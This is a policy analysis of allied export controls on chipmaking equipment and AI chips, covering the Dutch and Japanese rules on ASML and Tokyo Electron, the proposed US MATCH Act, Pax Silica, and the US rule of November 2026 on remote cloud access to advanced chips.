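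Secrecy also caused problems. Newspapers had reported that controls were coming, so Chinese buyers knew to hurry, while ASML and its investors had not been told exactly what the company could still sell.

### What each government controlled

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure on 8 March 2023 in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She promised controls on the most advanced immersion and deposition technology, chosen as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting supply chains or putting Dutch companies at an unfair disadvantage. ASML had to infer which machines she meant. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), it took "most advanced" to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, and told investors to expect no material effect on its results.

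Japan published its plan on 31 March and issued the final rules on 23 May. They took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW, gives the same two starting dates.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
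|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Equipment | Eleven types used only for advanced chips; any type if the Chinese factory makes advanced chips | 23 types: 11 for deposition, 4 lithography, 3 etching, 3 cleaning, 1 heat treatment, 1 inspection | Newer immersion scanners; three kinds of deposition machine; protective films for EUV masks and the machines that make them |
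| Destinations | China | All | All outside the EU |
| Treatment of applications | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case |

The Dutch *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) brought immersion scanners under export control by lowering the constant in the Wassenaar formula from 0.35 to 0.25. The old constant had left immersion machines just outside the 45-nanometre limit, which the Dutch kept. With the new constant, an immersion machine came out at about 36 nanometres (193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35) and needed a licence. A dry machine with a lens aperture of 0.93 still came out at about 52 nanometres and did not need one.

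A second condition limited the rule to machines that could align a new pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.5 nanometres. This exempted ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Chinese factories could also use for advanced chips if they exposed each layer several times.

Officials expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that, and estimated one-off paperwork costs of at most €334,000 for all companies together. A top immersion machine sold for €80 million to €90 million, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). The burden on ASML therefore depended almost entirely on how many applications the minister refused.

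Japan's list was much broader. Chiang and Ke of DIGITIMES expected it to hurt Japanese suppliers more than the other countries' rules hurt theirs, because Japanese suppliers had larger market shares in China. Despite the list's breadth, Japanese law did not control a machine's shipment to a third country once a buyer had legally imported it from Japan, though METI could ask the exporter to report such shipments, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

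Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China as the target of its controls. Schreinemacher told parliament in April 2023 that Dutch export policy was "country-neutral" (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Japan required stricter procedures for about 160 destinations, including China, and lighter ones for 42 territories that it considered to have adequate controls, as Toh and Ogura report in *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China*. Japan also said that it was not aligning itself with the American measures.

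The neutral wording did not persuade Beijing. It condemned the Japanese plan on the day of publication, just before the first visit to China by a Japanese foreign minister in more than three years (Hasegawa and Hiyama, 2023, *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment*). The wording did give the allies a legal defence and a way to approve harmless sales. It also meant that the published rules stopped no shipment by themselves, so Washington had to rely on licence decisions it could not see.

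### What China bought during the delay

Japan's controls began more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Washington had wanted the stricter Dutch rules to apply fully from 1 September 2023, but the Dutch foreign ministry obtained a transition period until the end of the year, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. ASML received licences to ship some of its newest machines during those months, so the delay for these machines was close to 15 months.

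Chinese companies rushed to stockpile lithography machines before the September deadline, according to the research firm JW Insights, cited in an August 2023 news report reposted on a Dutch investors' forum. ASML's sales followed the same pattern. China provided about 15% of the company's sales early in 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and ASML's quarterly results show how China's share of machine sales then changed.

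| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Dutch rules |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | Government announces controls |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | Government publishes the final text |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | Licence requirement begins |
| October–December 2023 | 39% | Transition period |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | Newest immersion machines blocked |
| April–June 2024 | 49% | No change |
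| July–September 2024 | 47% | Requirement extends to older immersion machines |

ASML sold about €5.3 billion of machines in both the first and third quarters of 2023. Between those quarters, its sales to China rose from roughly €0.4 billion to €2.4 billion, while sales everywhere else fell by about €2 billion.

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, attributed the company's 2023 sales to China to a backlog of orders. In the 2023 annual report, as quoted by TechPowerUp, he said that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years, and that ASML could finally supply them when other customers postponed deliveries. The fall in sales elsewhere supports his account. But Chinese customers may also have been stockpiling, since a company that expects a ban has good reason to accept delivery of an old order at once.

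The 2024 figures suggest that most of the purchases were of machines the first Dutch rule did not cover. If Chinese companies had mainly been buying the newest immersion scanners, their share should have dropped sharply after January 2024, but it rose. The table therefore overstates how much an earlier Dutch rule with the same technical limits would have stopped. It also shows how much business those limits still allowed, including sales of machines Washington already wanted to control.

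At the end of 2023 the Dutch government partially revoked a licence for ASML to ship its NXT:2050i and 2100i machines. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says this affected a small number of Chinese customers. The regulation lets the minister revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy. Computable reports that some machines were ready to ship. Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure, and the licence was already close to expiring.

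Baazil and Koc's book has a chapter on a broken gentlemen's agreement and anger in the White House. According to 3DTested's summary of the book, *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, ASML sold more machines than an agreement on China allowed. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML denies that it consciously broke any agreement with any government. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because no limit was published. Allies that want to cap sales during a transition would do better to write the limit into the licences, where customs officers can enforce it.

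Stockpiled machines still depend on their suppliers for service. By April 2024 Washington was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold to China before the controls began, Fortune (2024) reports. Schreinemacher had told parliament a year earlier that Dutch staff always help install such machines and keep them working, and that this work needs export licences. Cutting off service could offset some of China's stockpiling in 2023. It would also break promises to existing customers, so ASML would lose more goodwill than by refusing new orders.

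### The second American move and the Dutch response

In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to the older immersion scanners that the Dutch had deliberately left out of theirs. To do this, it cut the de minimis threshold to zero for scanners that buyers would use to make advanced chips. Schreinemacher said the change would affect only six Chinese factories, but members of parliament still objected, according to *Dutch MPs criticise new US export ban on ASML chip machine*.

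They objected because the decision bypassed a partner that had just acted. The Netherlands had negotiated for months and published as narrow a list as it could. Seven weeks after that list took effect, Washington in practice replaced it with a longer one. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, describes concern about whether the Netherlands could still decide on its own exports, and debate over whether the EU could respond with its new instrument against economic coercion.

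The Dutch government resolved the dispute by adopting the American line and, from 7 September 2024, requiring licences for the older immersion machines as well. Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, gave security as her reason. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that the measure was not an export ban.

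The updated Dutch license requirement moved licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i from Washington to The Hague because of the exemption in the American rule. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML called this a technical change and said it expected no effect on its finances. The Netherlands regained authority over these sales only after accepting that the sales needed to be controlled.

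One day's notice left customers no time to rush in new orders. Existing Dutch licences stayed valid on their old terms, according to the Staatscourant (2024). Officials kept this protection in the next extension, which began on 1 April 2025. It is fair to exporters, but it means a government planning new controls should stop issuing long licences some months beforehand.

### Whether it helped to move first

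CSIS judged in early 2023 that the American gamble of imposing controls before its allies did had paid off. The timing supports this, since American officials had pressed both allies for wider controls well before October 2022, but agreement came less than four months after Washington acted. Moving first also helped because, if American companies had still been selling advanced etching and deposition machines in China, Dutch and Japanese ministers could have refused on that ground alone.

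Other influences make it hard to credit the result to the order of events alone. The president personally raised the issue with both prime ministers. Dick Schoof, a later Dutch prime minister, recalled that the Biden administration "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The Dutch also knew that Washington could extend its foreign direct product rule from chips to machines. In addition, CSIS relied partly on officials who had reason to present the result as a success.

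The opposite view is that the United States damaged trust and gave China time to stockpile by acting alone. The evidence of lost trust mostly concerns the second American move. In December 2022 the Dutch minister responded mildly to the October rules, calling them unilateral and asking for talks about their side effects. The argument over sovereignty broke out a year later, after the Netherlands had done most of what Washington wanted.

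Chinese companies were already stockpiling machines before October 2022, so the American rules did not start the rush, although buyers could infer from them which machines might be restricted next. Waiting until all three governments were ready would have been worse in one respect, because China could also have kept buying American machines through most of 2023. The avoidable delay came after the January understanding, when the Dutch gave almost six months' public notice and then allowed shipments for four more months. Technical drafting cannot explain much of that delay, since the entry for lithography machines is only a few lines long.

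Schreinemacher's reason was that companies needed time to adapt. A government could give them that time without leaving shipments uncontrolled by requiring licences at once for every immersion machine, approving harmless orders quickly, and publishing the narrower technical limits when they were ready. The rule of September 2024 suggests that the Dutch could impose the licence requirement in a day. Japan would need to invoke its exception for urgent cases to skip public comment.

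A state issuing an acceleration warning still has good reason to bear costs first, provided it then lets its partners decide on any extension. The 15-month timetable of 2022 and 2023 would be harder to accept, because at the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would double about four times in that period, a roughly sixteenfold increase. Delaying controls on chipmaking machines, which take years to affect the supply of compute, does less harm than delaying controls on chips or access to models would.

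The understanding did not settle the dispute for good. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that in April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China that autumn and urged the administration to intervene. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised the suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. DutchNews.nl (2026) notes that Washington had aired such suspicions before without producing evidence. The three governments never published the terms they agreed in January 2023, so when an American official thinks the Dutch are allowing too much, neither side has an agreed text to cite.

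## Inviting or compelling allies that hesitate

The January 2023 understanding left the Netherlands and Japan to apply their own rules, and Washington has since tried several ways to bring those rules closer to American ones. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended US controls to foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted most allies. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The MATCH Act, which Congress is about to attach to its annual defence bill, would set a deadline for allies to adopt American controls and impose those controls on their exports if they missed it.

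### Exempting allies that have their own controls

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule from chips to the machines that make them. A tool built abroad with US technology, or containing a chip made with it, could need a US licence for export to China. The department exempted equipment from 33 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, much as it had exempted its partners from the Russia rules in 2022. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

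An exemption can start on the day of the rule, and it keeps a Dutch company answerable to Dutch officials. But the exempt country's controls may be looser than the American ones. The largest difference today is in servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, may not service equipment in China's advanced factories. ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for machines their governments would no longer let them sell.

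Washington could take a country off the exempt list, but that would mean publicly accusing an ally. The United States has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and members of Congress have lost patience.

### The MATCH Act step by step

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would require American officials to start negotiating with allies on the day it became law. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. Officials would ask each ally that makes chipmaking equipment to adopt a countrywide policy of denial for listed machines going to China or a few other states. They would also ask for a policy of denial on almost any goods or repairs for particular factories, including every Chinese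 plant that makes advanced chips and any plant linked to Huawei, SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker. Factories that foreign companies already run in China would be exempt, which would protect Samsung and TSMC.

Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments would send Congress a list of the equipment and factories. A machine belongs on the list if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. The bill requires the list to include certain machines, among them all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay". Overlay is a measure of alignment precision, and the Dutch used it in 2023 to leave ASML's older models uncontrolled.

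At 90 days, officials would brief two congressional committees on the talks, incentives that might help, and the allies that had not yet acted. At 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier had adopted both kinds of control, or name those that had not. The United States would then apply its own controls to exports from the named countries and refuse to permit servicing at the listed factories.

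The bill would give the United States jurisdiction over any foreign machine that contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. Almost every modern machine would meet that definition. Officials could instead restrict American parts, for example by forbidding ASML's subsidiary in San Diego to supply light sources for scanners bound for China.

Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" under its own law and reported what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. Once an ally complied, they could lift the American controls on its exports. If the ally later weakened its rules, officials would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that it had. The Act would expire after five years.

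The release clause is flawed from an ally's point of view because it provides that officials "may" end the controls, not that they must. A country that had done everything asked of it would have no right to be released.

Some allied laws also make the deadline hard to meet. The Dutch government could require licences for more machines within a day and then refuse every application to export them to China, and the bill accepts measures with "the same practical effect" as a countrywide ban. But to block all goods for a named Chinese factory, it would probably need EU sanctions or a new law. It could therefore miss the deadline even if it were willing to act, and the single extension might not be long enough.

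### What changed on the way to the defence bill

Within weeks, the bill's sponsors were scaling it back but keeping its countrywide limit on immersion scanners, according to a mid-April Reuters report relayed in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). Baumgartner then offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

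| | As introduced, April | Committee text, April | Negotiated version, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 | Not yet public |
| Progress report on talks | Day 90 | Day 120 | Not yet public |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 | Day 150 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not yet public |
| Licence applications for listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Not yet public |
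| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, always refused | Licence needed | US permission needed |

The committee text gave allies more time but tightened the bill elsewhere. Officials could not use the extension to let an ally keep weaker controls than the American ones. They would also have to send is-informed letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers, setting out the new rules and the penalties for breaking them. The controls could return if an ally weakened its own, whether in its published law or in its licensing practice.

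In June, Baumgartner offered another version as an addition to the House defence bill. That text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have officials consult allies when drawing up the list. It would also let officials certify an ally's compliance to Congress in confidence, which would help a government that wanted to comply without provoking Beijing.

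The Senate's version, published by the US Congress, would have officials "encourage" allies to adopt controls. ChinaTalk found that it put more weight on positive incentives but was the same in substance. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate would attach the MATCH Act to its defence bill, along with two bills about chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In August, three conservative groups wrote to House leaders asking them to keep all three bills in the final law, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026).

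The last obstacle among the negotiators was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the negotiators had agreed to give allies 150 days and to require ASML and others to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. The April bill would have banned such work outright.

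On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act is still a bill. House and Senate leaders have agreed to include it in the defence package, which Bloomberg expects them to release within days. Both chambers must then pass the package and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this one will probably pass too. If the president signed it on 20 December, allies would have until 19 May 2027.

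The softer servicing rule may matter less than it appears to. A permit system can work as a ban if US officials refuse every application, or change very little if they approve most of them. It also lets those officials decide whether a Dutch engineer can visit a Chinese factory, which is what the Dutch government objects to most.

### The argument about unequal burdens

The bill's supporters argue that American companies have lost money under a policy that benefits their foreign competitors. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, contends that US toolmakers face tougher rules than Dutch and Japanese ones. It adds that buyers named in the rules can easily evade them through front companies, so only a countrywide ban will work. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China brings in up to a quarter of some allied companies' income.

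The supporters also think they have been patient. More than four years after the first American rules, Dutch and Japanese companies still maintain machines in factories that make advanced Chinese chips. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all these machines would stop working within a year without this maintenance.

American toolmakers still sell in China, however. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* puts the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA at $19 billion in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34%. Some of that equipment presumably came from factories in other countries. The three companies have a fair complaint about servicing and the most advanced machines, but the sales figures do not support the broader claim that allies have taken over their market.

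Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that US export rules already allow a response to servicing. If so, Congress could take a narrower approach, leaving the general question of jurisdiction alone and pressing the Commerce Department to use the powers it has.

### The Dutch and European objection

The Dutch government has already restricted most of the machines the US MATCH Act covers, so the dispute is largely about who decides on the restrictions. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. The government formally rejected the bill over sovereignty and economic risk, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026). Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called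 it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

Members of the Dutch parliament have taken the same position. 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on Digitimes, describes them urging the government to resist, with some calling for protection at the European level. Other EU governments have supported the Dutch, and the European Commission holds that allies should agree on controls together.

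Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to a Het Financieele Dagblad estimate cited in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China provided around 30% of the company's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The estimate dates from October, before negotiators softened the servicing rule, so the loss would be smaller if Washington issued permits freely.

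One of the EU's two legal ways to respond is its anti-coercion regulation, in force since December 2023. The regulation applies when a foreign state uses or threatens trade measures to make a member state adopt a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description closely. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have another eight weeks to decide. They decide by qualified majority, so no single country could veto a finding of coercion. The process would take about 176 days, so it would miss the allies' deadline unless it began before the bill became law.

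The Commission could also add the Act to the EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from obeying certain foreign laws. ASML could not then obey both European and American law, and it cannot build its machines without American parts. European companies mostly left Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, although the blocking statute forbade them from complying. ASML would probably follow American law too.

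ChinaTalk describes how allied governments resisted in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Washington withdrew its order a few months later.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the MATCH Act would end the same way as the 1982 pipeline order. Western European leaders thought the pipeline was vital to their energy supply, whereas a ban on machine sales hurts particular companies. The 1982 order came with little consultation, while talks about chipmaking equipment have gone on for years. The allies have also put up with worse, including threats to annex Greenland and the sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June.

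These are good reasons to expect that the Dutch would give way, but the last one can be read differently. Although past disputes did not lead European governments to break with Washington, each one may have made them more willing to refuse its next request.

### Whether a ban speeds up Chinese substitution

ASML says the bill is a bad idea because a blockade would push China to develop its own machines faster. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it could still be right. Whether it is right seems to depend on the type of machine.

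Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk. They may be slower, and Chinese companies could not immediately build enough to replace every Tokyo Electron machine, but a ban would guarantee those companies a market. By contrast, ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese production of advanced chips might collapse for some years if ASML's lithography scanners stopped working, so ASML's argument is weakest for its own machines.

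Chiu writes that China's new immersion scanners are not ready for production but that allied and American servicing is speeding up their progress. This is close to the opposite of ASML's claim. Both could be true, since a ban on servicing would give China more reason to build its own scanner while removing some of the help it gets.

A servicing ban would also work more slowly than its supporters hope. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there after their employers withdrew, probably on better pay. Spare parts would be the harder problem. A scanner's laser wears out, and the replacement usually comes from ASML's American subsidiary or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk found the bill too vague to tell whether those suppliers could keep delivering. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, and unauthorised makers of copied parts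 might fill part of the gap.

For a government worried about AI acceleration, timing matters more than the final outcome. Chinese substitution takes years whatever the incentives. If unserviced machines began to fail within a year, a servicing ban would reduce the supply of new Chinese chips sooner than a ban on new machines. A servicing ban is the only equipment measure that might have an effect in the time a warning allows, so it is worth more in negotiations than its place in the bill suggests.

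### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is an attempt to attract allies without threatening them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration at the start, and Dutch officials attended the first meeting but did not sign. The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members promise to cooperate on investment and on reducing risky dependence, but they are not obliged to adopt export controls.

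The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, while campaigning against the MATCH Act. Martindale (*US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026) called it an important addition because chip factories depend heavily on ASML, and noted that the tension over the bill remained.

Joining Pax Silica required little of the Dutch and secured few export controls for Washington. A benefit that a country receives whatever it exports to China gives it no incentive to restrict those exports. The United States could change this by reserving some benefits, such as early access to new American chips, for members with matching rules. But Pax Silica would then become a gentler form of the MATCH Act, and the Dutch might not have joined on those terms.

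Pax Silica would be more practical as a place to prepare, like the US-EU working group that preceded the Russia controls. It includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so a small technical group within it could draft control-list entries for an emergency. Taiwan would also need to take part.

### What allies could ask for after a warning

No ally has published its terms for joining controls after a warning of AI acceleration. Some would demand limits on American developers, and allies' recent grievances suggest what their other terms would be.

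After the June order on Anthropic's models, hesitant allies would probably want guaranteed access to American AI first. A government that gave up exports to protect an American lead in AI would not want to be cut off from the technology. A verbal promise would be of little use, since the Commerce Department could issue another such order at any time. A licence issued in advance for a fixed period, which officials could revoke only after several months' notice, would be more convincing.

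Even so, guaranteeing allies access to new models conflicts with the reason for the warning. If a new model were dangerous, the United States might want to withhold it from nearly everyone. The two sides could agree that an allied government agency would receive any model that comparable American civilian agencies received. An ally could also reasonably insist on being told about models that a company was using only internally, because those would be the ones doing the AI research.

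Compensation is simpler to calculate but harder to arrange. If ASML lost the full $9 billion of sales, and half of that would have been profit, replacing the profit would cost $4.5 billion. The cost would fall to $3 billion if other customers bought a third of the machines. Strong demand for AI chips might make those sales possible.

Congress would find it awkward to pay a Dutch company for a loss that American toolmakers have borne since 2022. If the Dutch government paid, it would generally need the European Commission's approval under state aid rules. Guaranteed orders could avoid both problems. Allied governments already subsidise new chip factories at home and could bring forward purchases of the machines that China would have bought. Such orders would not replace income from servicing scanners already in China or address Chinese retaliation, which could hit Dutch or Japanese companies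 that have no connection with chips.

Allies would also want a say in when the measures end. Under the MATCH Act, an ally could have American controls lifted from its own exports by imposing equivalent controls itself, but it would have no way to propose ending the underlying restrictions. Writing the restrictions into a statute also makes them harder to end. ChinaTalk sees this as an advantage, since American negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had limited what they could offer. But it would be a serious drawback for allies that supported the controls in order to trade them for a wider agreement on AI.

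The EU's economic sanctions on Russia offer a better model. They expire every six months unless all member governments renew them. In a group of six supplier states, however, requiring unanimity would let one government end the controls for everybody, and its companies would then take over the trade. Renewal by four votes out of six would give each member regular influence without a veto. A government that lost the vote could leave, but it would have to do so openly.

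### Whether a threat now weakens consent later

The history of chipmaking controls gives some support for using threats. The Dutch gave in to American pressure to restrict exports of EUV scanners in 2019 and older scanners in 2024. A threat can also help an allied minister, who can tell Beijing that they had no choice under American law. And if the MATCH Act passed and the allies complied by May 2027, the rules on chipmaking machines would already be in place when a later warning arrived, so governments could focus on chips and rented compute.

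But threats work mainly when the threatening state can see and punish non-compliance. American officials can read a new Dutch regulation, but they cannot easily tell whether the licensing office checks each buyer carefully or whether Dutch intelligence shares what it learns about smuggling. After a warning, the United States would depend on allies for this kind of help. It would also need them to accept confidential evidence from an American company as honest, and a sceptical Dutch minister would ask whether that evidence was just a new justification for measures Washington had been demanding for years.

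An allied government could also have trouble defending a servicing ban in court. European courts test whether a restriction on trade is proportionate to its purpose, and Jetten has now publicly called such a ban disproportionate. If his government adopted one after an acceleration warning, a company that lost a licence could cite his words, and the government would have to show that new evidence had changed its mind. If it adopted the ban only because of an American deadline, it would have trouble presenting it as a matter of Dutch public security at all.

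A 150-day deadline would be too slow after a warning. AI time horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in that time at METR's estimated rate, and Chinese buyers would have five months to stock up. An exemption that began as soon as an ally suspended its own licences would act faster and give the ally something in return. If the MATCH Act's deadline were already running, Washington could offer the full extension to every government that suspended its licences on the first day. The April text would allow this, since a suspension is a verifiable step under the ally's own law and also prevents stockpiling.

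## Controlling chips already installed: cloud access, model access and location tracking

Export licences apply when a chip leaves a country or changes hands, so they do not cover remote access to chips already in a data centre. An AI company in Shenzhen can rent an H100 in Malaysia, train a model on it over the internet and download the result. It can also query an American model through an ordinary account. Once a smuggled chip is running in China, customs officers can no longer intercept it.

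Smuggling may account for a large part of China's computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate it at 100,000 to 1 million H100s, or 4% to 36% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk attributes to the country.

Allies can restrict access to rented chips through the companies that own the data centres, and to models through the companies that run them. They have to locate smuggled chips before they can act against them. These measures don't affect chips that a Chinese company bought legally and runs in China, because their location is no secret and no foreign company controls them.

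### Whether renting a chip is an export

For years the US Commerce Department did not treat providing cloud access to computing as an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position to three advisory opinions. In 2009 the department wrote that a company renting out computing capacity is not the exporter of whatever its customer makes with it. In 2011 it added that such a company needs no export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of software.

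These opinions answered particular questions from cloud companies. The department never meant them as a complete set of rules, but a large industry grew up relying on them. After October 2022, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could generally still rent one, in the United States or elsewhere.

The House of Representatives has voted twice to change this. Its first bill stalled in the Senate in 2024. The second, the *Remote Access Security Act*, passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and would let the commerce secretary require a licence for remote access. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different location. The secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes reckless and negligent access, so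 a cloud company could probably face penalties over a customer it should have checked.

The Act would allow the Commerce Department to require licences, but the department would still have to write rules specifying which chips and customers need one. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

According to Latham & Watkins, a Senate version introduced in December 2025 refers to the training of models that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct abusive surveillance. That list does not include models that speed up AI research, so a government preparing for AI acceleration should prefer the House text, which leaves the judgement of risk to the secretary. In March 2026 the bill was before the Senate Banking Committee, and it is not one of the three chip bills that Senate leaders chose in July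 for the defence package.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of those three bills, mainly covers shipments. As introduced in December 2025, it would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China, much as it reviews arms sales. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell what the final version will require for remote access until congressional leaders publish the defence package. China has already objected to all three bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

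### The American rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. If allies want to copy the text, their usual contacts in Washington may not be the people who drafted it.

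The rule regulates the chip, so it avoids the old question about renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

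Computing power counts as significant when the chips' combined score exceeds 12 million on the scale the Commerce Department uses for export controls. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their top eight-bit speed, that many chips would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The rule therefore covers customers who want to train large models quickly, but a customer could stay below the threshold by using fewer chips for longer.

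The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after delivery. If a data centre operator in Thailand imported chips for local customers and now wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a licence first. Operators must add up the chips across sites that they run as a single system.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat works on operators that plan to buy more American chips, but is much less effective against those that already own all the chips they want.

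BIS describes the rule as a response to arrangements in third countries. A chip that an American company buys and runs in Virginia is never exported, so the rule does not seem to cover a Chinese customer who rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. It exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. The US government can therefore limit how many chips reach these countries as well as who rents them.

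### How one permissive ally could undo the others' controls

Export law in the EU, Britain and Japan covers goods, as well as software and technology sent abroad electronically. A customer can rent a chip without receiving any of these, by supplying their own program and taking away only the results. None of the three jurisdictions appears to have a general requirement to license such rentals.

Sanctions are an exception. The EU's nineteenth sanctions package against Russia, adopted in October 2025, bans European companies from providing high-performance computing and AI services to the Russian government and Russian companies. The EU could adapt the text of this ban to another country if every member government agreed.

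Allies need to act together on rented chips. Suppose that five allies each have 10,000 chips available for foreign customers, and that companies from a rival state rent 4,000 in each country, or 20,000 in all. Four of the allies ban these rentals on the same day. The customers lose 16,000 chips, but they keep their 4,000 in the fifth country and can rent the 6,000 still available there. They would then have 10,000 chips, half of what they had before.

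Operators in the fifth country now have full data centres and can charge more. If they import another 10,000 chips, the rival's companies will again have access to 20,000. The other four allies' export rules do not prevent these imports, because the buyer is a company in a friendly state. Backfilling chipmaking equipment takes years of product development, whereas a cloud company needs only spare machines and a new contract to backfill computing capacity.

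The November rule reduces this danger for chips made with American technology, since it applies in allied countries too. But American officials cannot freely inspect the customer records of a data centre in Japan or France, so they depend on the local government to check them. A government that objects to the rule can give these checks a low priority. A group of allies could address this by exporting chips to a member only if it has a matching rule for rentals.

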